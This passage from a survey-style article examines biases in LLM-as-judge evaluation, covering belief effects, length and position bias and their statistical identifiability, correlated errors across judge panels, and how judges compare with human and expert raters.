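In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of belief more directly by giving judges a reference answer that they would think was wrong. They told the judges to mark a response correct if it matched the reference. If the real answer to a question was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the reference might name someone who has nothing to do with football. The judge should then pass a response naming that person and fail one naming Buffon. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 13 judges on a set of science questions.

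| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Half the responses matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and graded by its own answer would score close to zero. Most of the mistakes were rejections of matching responses. When Lee and colleagues instead used questions that a judge had got wrong, with the judge's wrong answer as the reference, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. So the judges could follow the instructions, and their accuracy fell because the reference conflicted with their own answers.

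Lee and colleagues write that the weakness persists in more capable models. That is true if "more capable" means larger, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones. But GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set of questions, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one.

Whether a judge *should* follow a reference it believes is wrong depends on where the reference came from. If a company has changed its refund policy, the judge should grade by the new policy rather than the old one. But Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. A judge that insisted on its own answer to those questions might have been right to do so.

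A judge's beliefs can also affect ratings that aren't supposed to be about truth. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. The bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" got 6. Neither offers evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. Telling judges to assess the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with it didn't solve the problem. In 88% of the failures, the judge gave a high score because the claim was true or widely accepted, often after noting that the argument lacked evidence.

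True claims may well persuade more people than false ones, which could justify the judges' scores. To rule out this explanation, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on about a thousand documents praising him. Its score for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. There are no facts about Anvik, so the belief itself must have changed the scores. The training was very heavy, with up to 500 passes through the same documents, so the experiment shows that beliefs can change scores but not how strongly they do so in ordinary use.

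The effect also varied widely between models. When well-written essays differed only in their conclusions, Gemma 2 9B scored those arguing for harmful stereotypes 3.4 points lower than their counterparts, while Llama 3.1 8B scored them 0.24 points lower. Safety training may contribute to such gaps, since it teaches models to reject harmful claims even when they are well argued.

A judge's mistaken beliefs can spread to models trained on its verdicts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), Yue trained small models to answer factual questions or decline to answer. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model trained on its verdicts then declined to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. The problem was not visible in the model's overall accuracy or its overall rate of declining.

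### What blinding removes

Blinding means hiding information from the grader, usually the author's identity. It works well against bias from labels because it removes the labels. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, LLM judges given no labels chose each author's version about half the time.

But graders can sometimes work out the author from the text. A regular user may recognize a chatbot's style, and a reviewer may know which laboratory uses a certain method. Morabito and colleagues point out that anonymous voting hides a model's identity only if voters can't infer it from the output. A published text such as Queneau's may also be in an LLM judge's training data.

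Blinding also does nothing about beliefs that the text itself triggers. The sentence about bleach names no author to hide, and removing its claim would leave nothing to grade. An evaluator can instead use a judge with different beliefs, or test the judge on matched arguments for opposite conclusions.

The other drawback is that the hidden information may be useful. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, a truthful label would have been evidence of quality, because stronger models did produce better work. Brown and colleagues saw the same trade-off with reviewers' notes, which always contradicted the judge. When the judge had been wrong, the note was therefore right, and following it corrected the mistake. Simple measures to make judges resist the notes prevented some harmful reversals but also some of these corrections. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Curse of Knowledge*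 that extra information in the prompt can help LLM judges but also bias them, and that the bias grows with task complexity.

How much accuracy is lost by blinding therefore depends on how much the grader can learn from the work alone, which is usually more for an essay than for a research proposal. One compromise is to have the grader record a verdict before seeing the name or the earlier review, and then allow a revision. Comparing the two verdicts shows how much the extra information changed the grader's judgment.

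## Can bias be separated from quality using the ratings alone?

Evaluators cannot hide an answer's length the way they can hide its author's name, so people who run chatbot rankings often collect verdicts as usual and try to subtract the effect of length afterwards. To do that, they need to know how much of a long answer's success comes from its length and how much from its quality. Xu and colleagues showed that if every answer has its own unknown quality, no number of comparisons is enough to separate the two.

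### Turning comparisons into scores

Most of these rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a quality q, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = q_A - q_B$$

An answer that is one point better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points better wins 88%. A computer finds the quality scores that best fit the verdicts. Win rates depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. Evaluators therefore fix one score by convention. For example, the ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets the score of the chatbot Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000.

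The obvious way to allow for length bias is to add a term for it:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = q_A - q_B + c\,(x_A - x_B)$$

Here x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and c is how strongly the judge favors long answers. If we could estimate c from the verdicts, the q values would measure quality with the length bias removed.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 88% of the time, and the short answer has a quality of 0. The long answer might have a quality of 1 and a bias of 1 in its favor, or a quality of 2 and no bias. The total is 2 in both cases, so both predict 88%.

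Comparing the long answer with other answers doesn't help. Here are two explanations of the same judge's verdicts on four answers:

| Answer | Length | Quality if the bias is 1 | Quality if the bias is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | 1 | 2 |
| B | Long | 0 | 1 |
| C | Short | 1 | 1 |
| D | Short | 0 | 0 |

Both explanations predict the same win rates for all six pairs. For example, A beats C 73% of the time, and B and C split their comparisons evenly. But C's quality depends on the bias. If there is no bias, C is worse than A and only as good as B. If the bias is 1, C is as good as A and better than B, and with a bias of 2, C would be the best of the four.

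In general, we can add any number δ to the quality of every long answer and subtract δ from c:

$$(q_A + \delta x_A) - (q_B + \delta x_B) + (c - \delta)(x_A - x_B) = q_A - q_B + c\,(x_A - x_B)$$

The predicted verdicts are the same for every value of c, so we can't tell from the verdicts which value is right. Statisticians say that c is not identified. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in educational and psychological testing have long known about this kind of problem, but complain that people who correct LLM judges often report c as if they had measured it.

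They also checked the result on 48 sets of verdicts from real LLM judges. For each set, they tried a range of values for c, re-estimated the qualities each time, and recorded how well the model fitted the verdicts. Within each set, the fit was the same to four decimal places for every value of c. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but were no more informative about c.

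### Where the "debiased" score comes from

Software will still give an answer if the evaluator adds a penalty for large values, a common way to keep estimates stable. When several explanations fit the ratings equally well, the penalty rather than the data determines which one the software returns. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to rank chatbots with several judges, makes the same point about settings that give identical predictions.

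Suppose 15 of 30 answers are long, and the long ones appear one point better on average. Xu and colleagues' model can explain this gap by raising its quality estimates for the 15 long answers or by raising one bias coefficient, and the second option incurs a much smaller penalty. With the penalties they used, their formula attributes about 99% of the gap to bias, and would do so even if the long answers were better because they contained more correct information.

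Correcting a score in this way therefore relies on the assumption that length and quality are unrelated. If longer answers tend to be better, the correction removes real differences in quality from the score along with the bias.

### When the assumption helps and when it hurts

Xu and colleagues tested the correction on the answers they had built from true and false statements so that length and quality were almost unrelated. Each judge compared 30 answers, and recall was the share of the five best that ended up in its top five. The table shows the result for one judge, along with tests on other collections. LLMBar contains pairs of answers with human verdicts, and in its adversarial subsets, such as Neighbor, the worse answer is meant to look attractive. SummEval contains machine-written summaries with human scores, and Nectar has seven answers per prompt, ranked by GPT-4.

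| Test | Are longer answers better? | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built answers, Llama-3.1-8B (recall) | No relation, by design | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset (agreement) | In 13% of pairs | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Natural subset (agreement) | In 56% of pairs | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| SummEval (recall) | Usually | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar (recall) | Usually | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The LLMBar gain is the most striking, but it doesn't come from ratings alone, because Xu and colleagues fitted that correction, which also covered formatting, to the human verdicts. In the Neighbor subset, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while people preferred it 13% of the time. Always picking the shorter answer would therefore match the human verdict about 87% of the time. The corrected judge agreed with people 86% of the time, which shows that its preference for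 length was misleading on these pairs, but not that it became good at judging them.

The losses are also imperfect evidence. Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4 may itself favor detailed answers. Nectar's rankings may therefore contain the bias that the correction was meant to remove. SummEval's human scores are better evidence, although length can also sway people.

In simulations, the correction helped less as the correlation between length and quality rose, and eventually it made results worse. The correlation at which this happened ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, and was higher for strongly biased judges, whose errors left more room for improvement. An evaluator can't check whether a task is past that point, because calculating the correlation requires knowing the quality. Correcting an unbiased judge also did harm, lowering recall from 0.86 to 0.79 in one simulation.

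On the built answers, the correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for five of the 15 judges, all of them cheap models. Only two of the five, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, judged enough sets of answers to rule out chance. Seven others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, already found all five of the best answers, so the correction couldn't improve their recall. But none of these seven judged more than three sets, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only one each. This is weak evidence that strong judges have no length bias, especially since Soumik found a large one in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

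### Rankings that give each chatbot one score

Public rankings usually estimate one quality score per chatbot, not one per answer. This lets them estimate the effect of length, because the same chatbot writes longer answers to some questions than to others. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, the rankings count the difference as an effect of length. But a chatbot's longer answers may also be its better ones, for example because it writes more about subjects it handles well.

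The best-known correction of this kind is for AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answers with its own on 805 instructions. Before the correction, a chatbot could score higher by writing longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted a model with terms for the chatbot, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero to predict how often the chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

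The same two prompts now gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo had probably favored length more than the voters did, though the increase in correlation falls just short of statistical significance. The smaller gap between the prompts is harder to interpret, because a concise answer may leave out something useful and so deserve to win less often.

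Dubois and colleagues also showed how to cheat the correction, using an extreme case. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, but left intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers won only 3.7% of comparisons. A correction without a penalty attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. The researchers then added a penalty on the length term, which attributed more of the losses to the chatbot's own quality and roughly halved the corrected win rate, to 12.2%. Less drastic changes in length also affect the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was asked for answers of different lengths.

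Evaluators have used similar corrections on people's votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and formatting to that site's ranking, and GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models. They warned that length and quality may rise together, since working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. They proposed randomized trials to test this.

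Scale AI's users also favored longer answers. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (chunks of text, often shorter than a word) longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also seemed to prefer answers that took longer to load. Correcting for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But reasoning takes time and can improve an answer, so the correction may have penalized some chatbots for reasoning. Scale AI found that reasoning helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, which were far more common.

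The Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark also fits chatbot quality and relative length together, according to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026). In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), Katoch, Selby and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.163 on MT-Bench and concluded that judges prefer longer responses "irrespective of content quality". But the coefficient shows only that a chatbot tended to do better when its answer was relatively long, which would also happen if those answers were more complete.

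### Why position bias is different

Evaluators can measure position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but length is part of each answer, so they can't vary it the same way. If every answer always kept the same position, position bias would be as hard to separate from quality as length bias is. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved this for a single pair in *BayesJudge*. Verdicts from one order determine only the sum of the preference and the bias, but adding verdicts from the other order determines each separately.

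Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't help with length bias. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both orders, the average recall of their biased judges stayed at 0.61.

Even for position, averaging the two orders isn't always enough. If a judge usually picks whichever answer comes first, its two verdicts on a pair tend to cancel out, and it looks unable to tell good answers from bad. Liu and colleagues calculated that averaging makes a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time appear only about 36% as sensitive to quality as it is. Including position in the model fixes this. On MT-Bench, their model without a position term ranked Claude v1 above GPT-4. Adding one reversed them, matching the ranking from human votes. The improvement affected only the top two of six chatbots, but it required no human labels.

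Self-preference is more like length. Suppose two companies each have one chatbot and one judge, and both judges split their verdicts evenly between the two chatbots. The chatbots may be equally good and the judges fair. Or the first chatbot may be better by one point, with its own company's judge marking it down by a point and the other judge favoring its own chatbot by a point. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, even if the second sounds odd. Liu and colleagues show that a judge from a third company can distinguish between them if it isn't biased toward either chatbot, because it would prefer the first chatbot only if the second explanation were true.

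This affects Katoch and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favors models from its own company. GPT-4 appears to have been the only judge in their data. If so, the ratings would look the same whether GPT-4 favored OpenAI's models or those models were better.

### Showing the same content at two lengths

An evaluator can make length behave more like position by presenting the same content in a short and a long version, which Xu and colleagues call a paired rendering design. They made the long version by adding the same kind of empty clauses they used in their test for length bias, and they required the model to give both versions the same quality. When a judge compares the two, quality cancels out, leaving only c and the position bias. If a judge with no position bias picks the long version 73% of the time, c is 1.

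They analyzed the same verdicts with and without this requirement. The table shows how much the fit, measured in nats (natural-logarithm units of likelihood), varied as c moved by up to one point in either direction from its best value.

| Pieces of content | Separate quality for each version | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 172.7 |

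A difference of 10.8 nats means the observed verdicts were about 50,000 times as probable under the best value of c as under the worst value in the range. So eight pieces of content, each in two versions, gave more information about the bias than thousands of comparisons analyzed without using the shared quality.

This design assumes that the two versions are equally good, although Xu and colleagues say that it restores identification instead of adding an assumption. For empty clauses, this assumption is much easier to defend than the claim that length and quality are unrelated across all answers. But the judge may respond differently to extra words that have some content.

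Producing the second version is also difficult when a language model does the rewriting. In *RATE*, a study of reward models, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that rewrites meant to change one feature often changed others. In one test, they added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the first letter. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, but only because GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors. Comparing the two versions would wrongly suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel.

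To solve this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typing errors, so comparing them correctly showed that the first letter made no difference. When they applied the method to reward models in general use, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested.

Double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typing errors but less so for length, because a model may add useful facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one.

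### Checking the correction against trusted labels

Evaluators who can't rewrite the answers can use a few trusted labels to test whether correcting for bias helps, though this doesn't measure the bias itself. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, they rank the answers with and without the correction, and use the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one.

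They tested the rule on 60 sets of verdicts from five judges, drawing the trusted labels 100 times for each set. With five labels, the rule wrongly turned the correction on in 2 of 6,000 decisions. With ten or more, it never did, although 60 sets are too few to rule out an error rate of up to 6%. These results are surprisingly good. Two rankings would often tie on five labels, and the rule as they describe it should turn the correction on when there is a tie, so the version they ran may have been stricter.

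The rule was much worse at recognizing when the correction would help. In those cases, it turned the correction on 22% of the time with five labels and 59% of the time with 40. Average recall with 40 labels was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been on. The check therefore protects evaluators well against harmful corrections but misses many useful ones.

Forty labels from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's comparisons for one set of 30 answers. The expense becomes minor if the result applies to a hundred similar sets. The result may not apply to a new kind of task, because the same judge's preference for long answers could mislead on factual questions but help on summaries.

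The labels also have to be trustworthy. If the strong judge shares the cheap judge's preference for elaborate answers, the uncorrected ranking will match the strong judge's labels better than the corrected one, and the evaluator will leave the bias in place. Human labels carry the same risk on tasks where people also favor length.

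## Can agreement among graders stand in for the truth?

Many evaluators have no trusted labels to check a correction against, only several graders who sometimes disagree. If the graders make mistakes independently, they will seldom all make the same one, so a verdict they share is probably right. Under this assumption, three graders are enough to estimate how accurate each one is without an answer key. But LLM judges often make the same mistakes.

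### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. Suppose graders A, B and C each label the same 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable. They all agree on 45 replies. On the rest, the other two outvote A 13 times, B 21 times and C 21 times. A simplified version of the method, which assumes that both labels are equally common and equally easy to get right, has four steps:

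1. Treat the majority verdict on each reply as right for now.
2. Count how often each grader matches it. A matches on 87 replies, and B and C on 79 each.
3. Use these figures to work out how likely each majority is to be right. When B and C outvote A, they may both be right and A wrong, which has a probability of 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.13 = 0.081. Or A may be right and both of them wrong, which has a probability of 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time.
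4. Recalculate each grader's accuracy, counting each of those 13 replies as 0.68 of a success for B and C and 0.32 for A, and treating the other replies in the same way. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

They settle at an accuracy of 90% for A and 70% for B and C.

| Who is outvoted | Replies | Chance the majority is right, first pass | Chance the majority is right, final |
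|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| A | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| B | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| C | 21 | 87% | 90% |

The method sides with A on the 13 replies where B and C outvote A. If its estimates are right, this raises the expected number of correct verdicts from about 87 to 90. The full method also estimates how common each label is and how often each grader confuses one label with another, so it can allow for a doctor who catches every dangerous reply but rejects many safe ones.

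It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy, but the algebra is short. Two graders with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, their rate of agreement p is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to

$$2p - 1 = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

A agrees with B on 66 replies and with C on 66, while B and C agree on 58. That makes three equations with three unknowns, and solving them for A gives

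$$(2a - 1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{0.16} = 0.64$$

so a is 0.9. Two graders would be too few, because they provide one equation with two unknowns. Even with three, accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would produce exactly the same agreement, so the method has to assume that graders are right more often than not.

Its central assumption is that graders' errors are independent given the truth. Once we know the right label for a reply, learning that grader B got it wrong should not help us predict whether grader C did.

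### Ranking chatbots with judges of unequal reliability

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, apply a similar idea to pairwise comparisons. They add one number per judge, γ, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \gamma\,(q_A - q_B)$$

Here q is a chatbot's quality, and γ is how sharply the judge distinguishes good chatbots from bad ones. If A's q is one point higher than B's, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and a judge with a γ of 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time. A judge with a γ of 0 chooses at random. A computer estimates every q and γ together from the verdicts, and judges with a low γ have little influence on the ranking.

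Doubling every γ and halving every difference in quality would leave the predictions unchanged, so γ measures a judge only relative to the rest of the panel. The researchers require γ to be positive, which rules out a mirror-image solution like the one in the three-grader example.

Treating all judges as equally reliable can make a ranking worse as the data grow. In simulations, the standard model's 95% confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong values as the number of comparisons rose, so they contained the true quality scores less and less often.

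In one test with real judges, Xu, Tan and colleagues combined six they considered weak with two they considered strong. The model gave the two strong judges the highest values of γ, 3.5 and 2.9, and one of the weak judges 0.05. Weighting the judges raised the ranking's correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. But the reference came from the same weighted model fitted to all the data, which favors the weighted method.

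A comparison with people's votes on Chatbot Arena is fairer. Across 20 chatbots, the weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking. Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as the human votes suggest, although its score was barely above Claude v1's (0.728 versus 0.725).

Xu, Tan and colleagues say that γ measures how strongly a judge distinguishes chatbots along the ranking their model learns, not how often the judge is right. If most of a panel prefers long answers, the learned ranking will partly reflect length, and a judge that closely follows length may get a high γ. The model assumes that judges' errors are independent, and they leave shared biases to future work.

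### Two markers with the same blind spot

If B and C in the three-grader example had trained together, they might always give the same verdict while each still being right 70% of the time. They would then agree with each other on all 100 replies and with A on 66. From these figures, the equations would give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 66%. The best grader would look like the worst, and the method would count B and C's shared wrong verdicts on 30 replies as correct.

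LLMs share mistakes much more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

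Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers serve as the key for grading other models, the judge overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Averaging many verdicts reduces noise, but less so when the graders' errors are correlated. A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes:

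$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, nine judges are worth nine votes. If ρ is 1, they are worth one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6.

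The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

The Dawid-Skene method didn't rescue the panel. The table shows accuracy on this task (MNLI), two related ones and RewardBench.

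| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The last row seems to favor the best single judge over a panel, but finding that judge requires an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model also beat the majority vote of 15 models, answering 90.5% of questions correctly compared with 84.3%. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was still 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random.

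Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by small Qwen3 models.

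Better judges can also be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
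| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the most effective votes, but the panel of three leading models was more accurate. Choosing judges only for their independence would have led an evaluator to the less accurate panel. The number of effective votes measures how much averaging reduces noise, and as Hossain and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

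Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 4% of the labels were wrong and all three leading judges gave the right answer on those pairs. If each judge had a measured accuracy of 92%, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.48 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among their weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels could hardly matter. Kohli's results are harder to explain this way, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on sentence pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same answer.

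Ignoring shared errors can also change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges compare better and worse answers in samples of 100 questions, which gave 1,000 votes per sample. A statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that counted each question once found one in 52%. Because judges share errors, adding more of them can't make up for having too few questions.

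### Consistent judges and Rwandan clinicians

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, in npj Digital Medicine) shows that agreement among LLM judges can be misleading. The study used about 500 questions from community health workers in Rwanda, each with six replies, five from LLMs and one from a local clinician. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. The table shows average agreement, measured with a form of kappa that gives partial credit when scores are close but not identical.

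| Who is compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The same LLM judge on repeated runs | 0.90 |
| Two different LLM judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| An LLM judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

Agreement among graders is not a good guide to accuracy. Judged by agreement alone, the LLM judges would look better than the clinicians. They agreed with one another much more than with the clinicians, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of the 11 criteria.

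"Matched" meant that the judge's average score was very probably within 0.2 points of the clinicians' average. This test is lenient in one respect, because a judge can get the average right while misjudging most individual replies.

Combining the judges helped only a little. A panel that gave all five equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion. Weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores raised this to five criteria, but those weights couldn't have been found without human scores. Weighting can balance harsh judges against generous ones (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respectively, in this case), but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges make. On demographic bias, nearly all of them gave every reply a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. A method based on agreement would have treated the LLMs' scores on that criterion as the most certain.

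The clinicians' scores aren't ground truth either. Pairs of clinicians scored the replies separately, then discussed any gap of more than one point. Williams and colleagues dropped 18 cases that the pairs couldn't resolve. The resulting scores are closer to Hume's joint verdict of qualified judges than to an independent record of the right answer. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM judge may sometimes disagree with clinicians because the LLM is right, and that their study can't detect this.

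### Human agreement as the yardstick

Most tests of LLM judges still treat human verdicts as the standard. For *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had rated. They tested 11 models, most of them now old, and found that the models' agreement with people depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on one set of comparisons about following instructions, but −0.24 on a set of safety ratings. People also disagreed with one another on the safety ratings, where a single rater's kappa with the human consensus was only 0.27.

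On numerical ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which LLMs also pick up easily. They warn that people and LLMs may appear to agree "simply because they are affected by similar biases".

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask the more practical question of whether an LLM would do the job at least as well as another human rater. Their test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It compares the LLM with each person in turn to see which agrees more with the remaining people. If rater 1 matches the others on 70% of items and the LLM matches them on 75%, the LLM is a reasonable substitute for rater 1. The test also allows somewhat for the LLM's lower cost.

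This is fairer than requiring an LLM to match the majority perfectly, which no person does either. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six LLMs passed with at least one of the prompting methods. This count is generous because many combinations of LLM and prompting method had a chance to pass on each dataset.

The test measures how well the LLM agrees with a group of raters, and the whole group can be wrong. The test is also easier to pass when the raters disagree a lot, since a careless rater is easy to outperform. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version that compares the LLM with a single expert, which helps if the expert is good.

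### When the experts disagree

Research proposals are a harder case, because even experts may not agree on which is better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 LLM-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. To check a researcher's preference between two proposals, the study compared it with the preferences of the pair she hadn't talked to.

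Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues report that discussion combined with a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. The filter seems to account for most of the increase. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was 49%. It rose only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

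For the final benchmark, the study kept only the 92 pairs where a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with the label an estimated 77% of the time. These pairs are unusually clear cases, so an LLM judge that did well on them might still struggle with typical proposals.

By the equation for the three graders, 77% agreement could mean that the labels and the other researchers are each right about 87% of the time, if they are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. In that case, even a flawless judge would match only about 87% of the labels. If the labels are perfect, the other researchers are right 77% of the time. But if the researchers share a mistaken view of what makes safety research useful, the labels could be much less accurate than either calculation suggests.

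A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so there are no results to compare with the labels.

The best LLM judge, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected by chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. A score reliably below chance would mean the judge was responding to a real difference but preferring the opposite of what the researchers did. With only 92 pairs, though, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the 41% could be due to chance.

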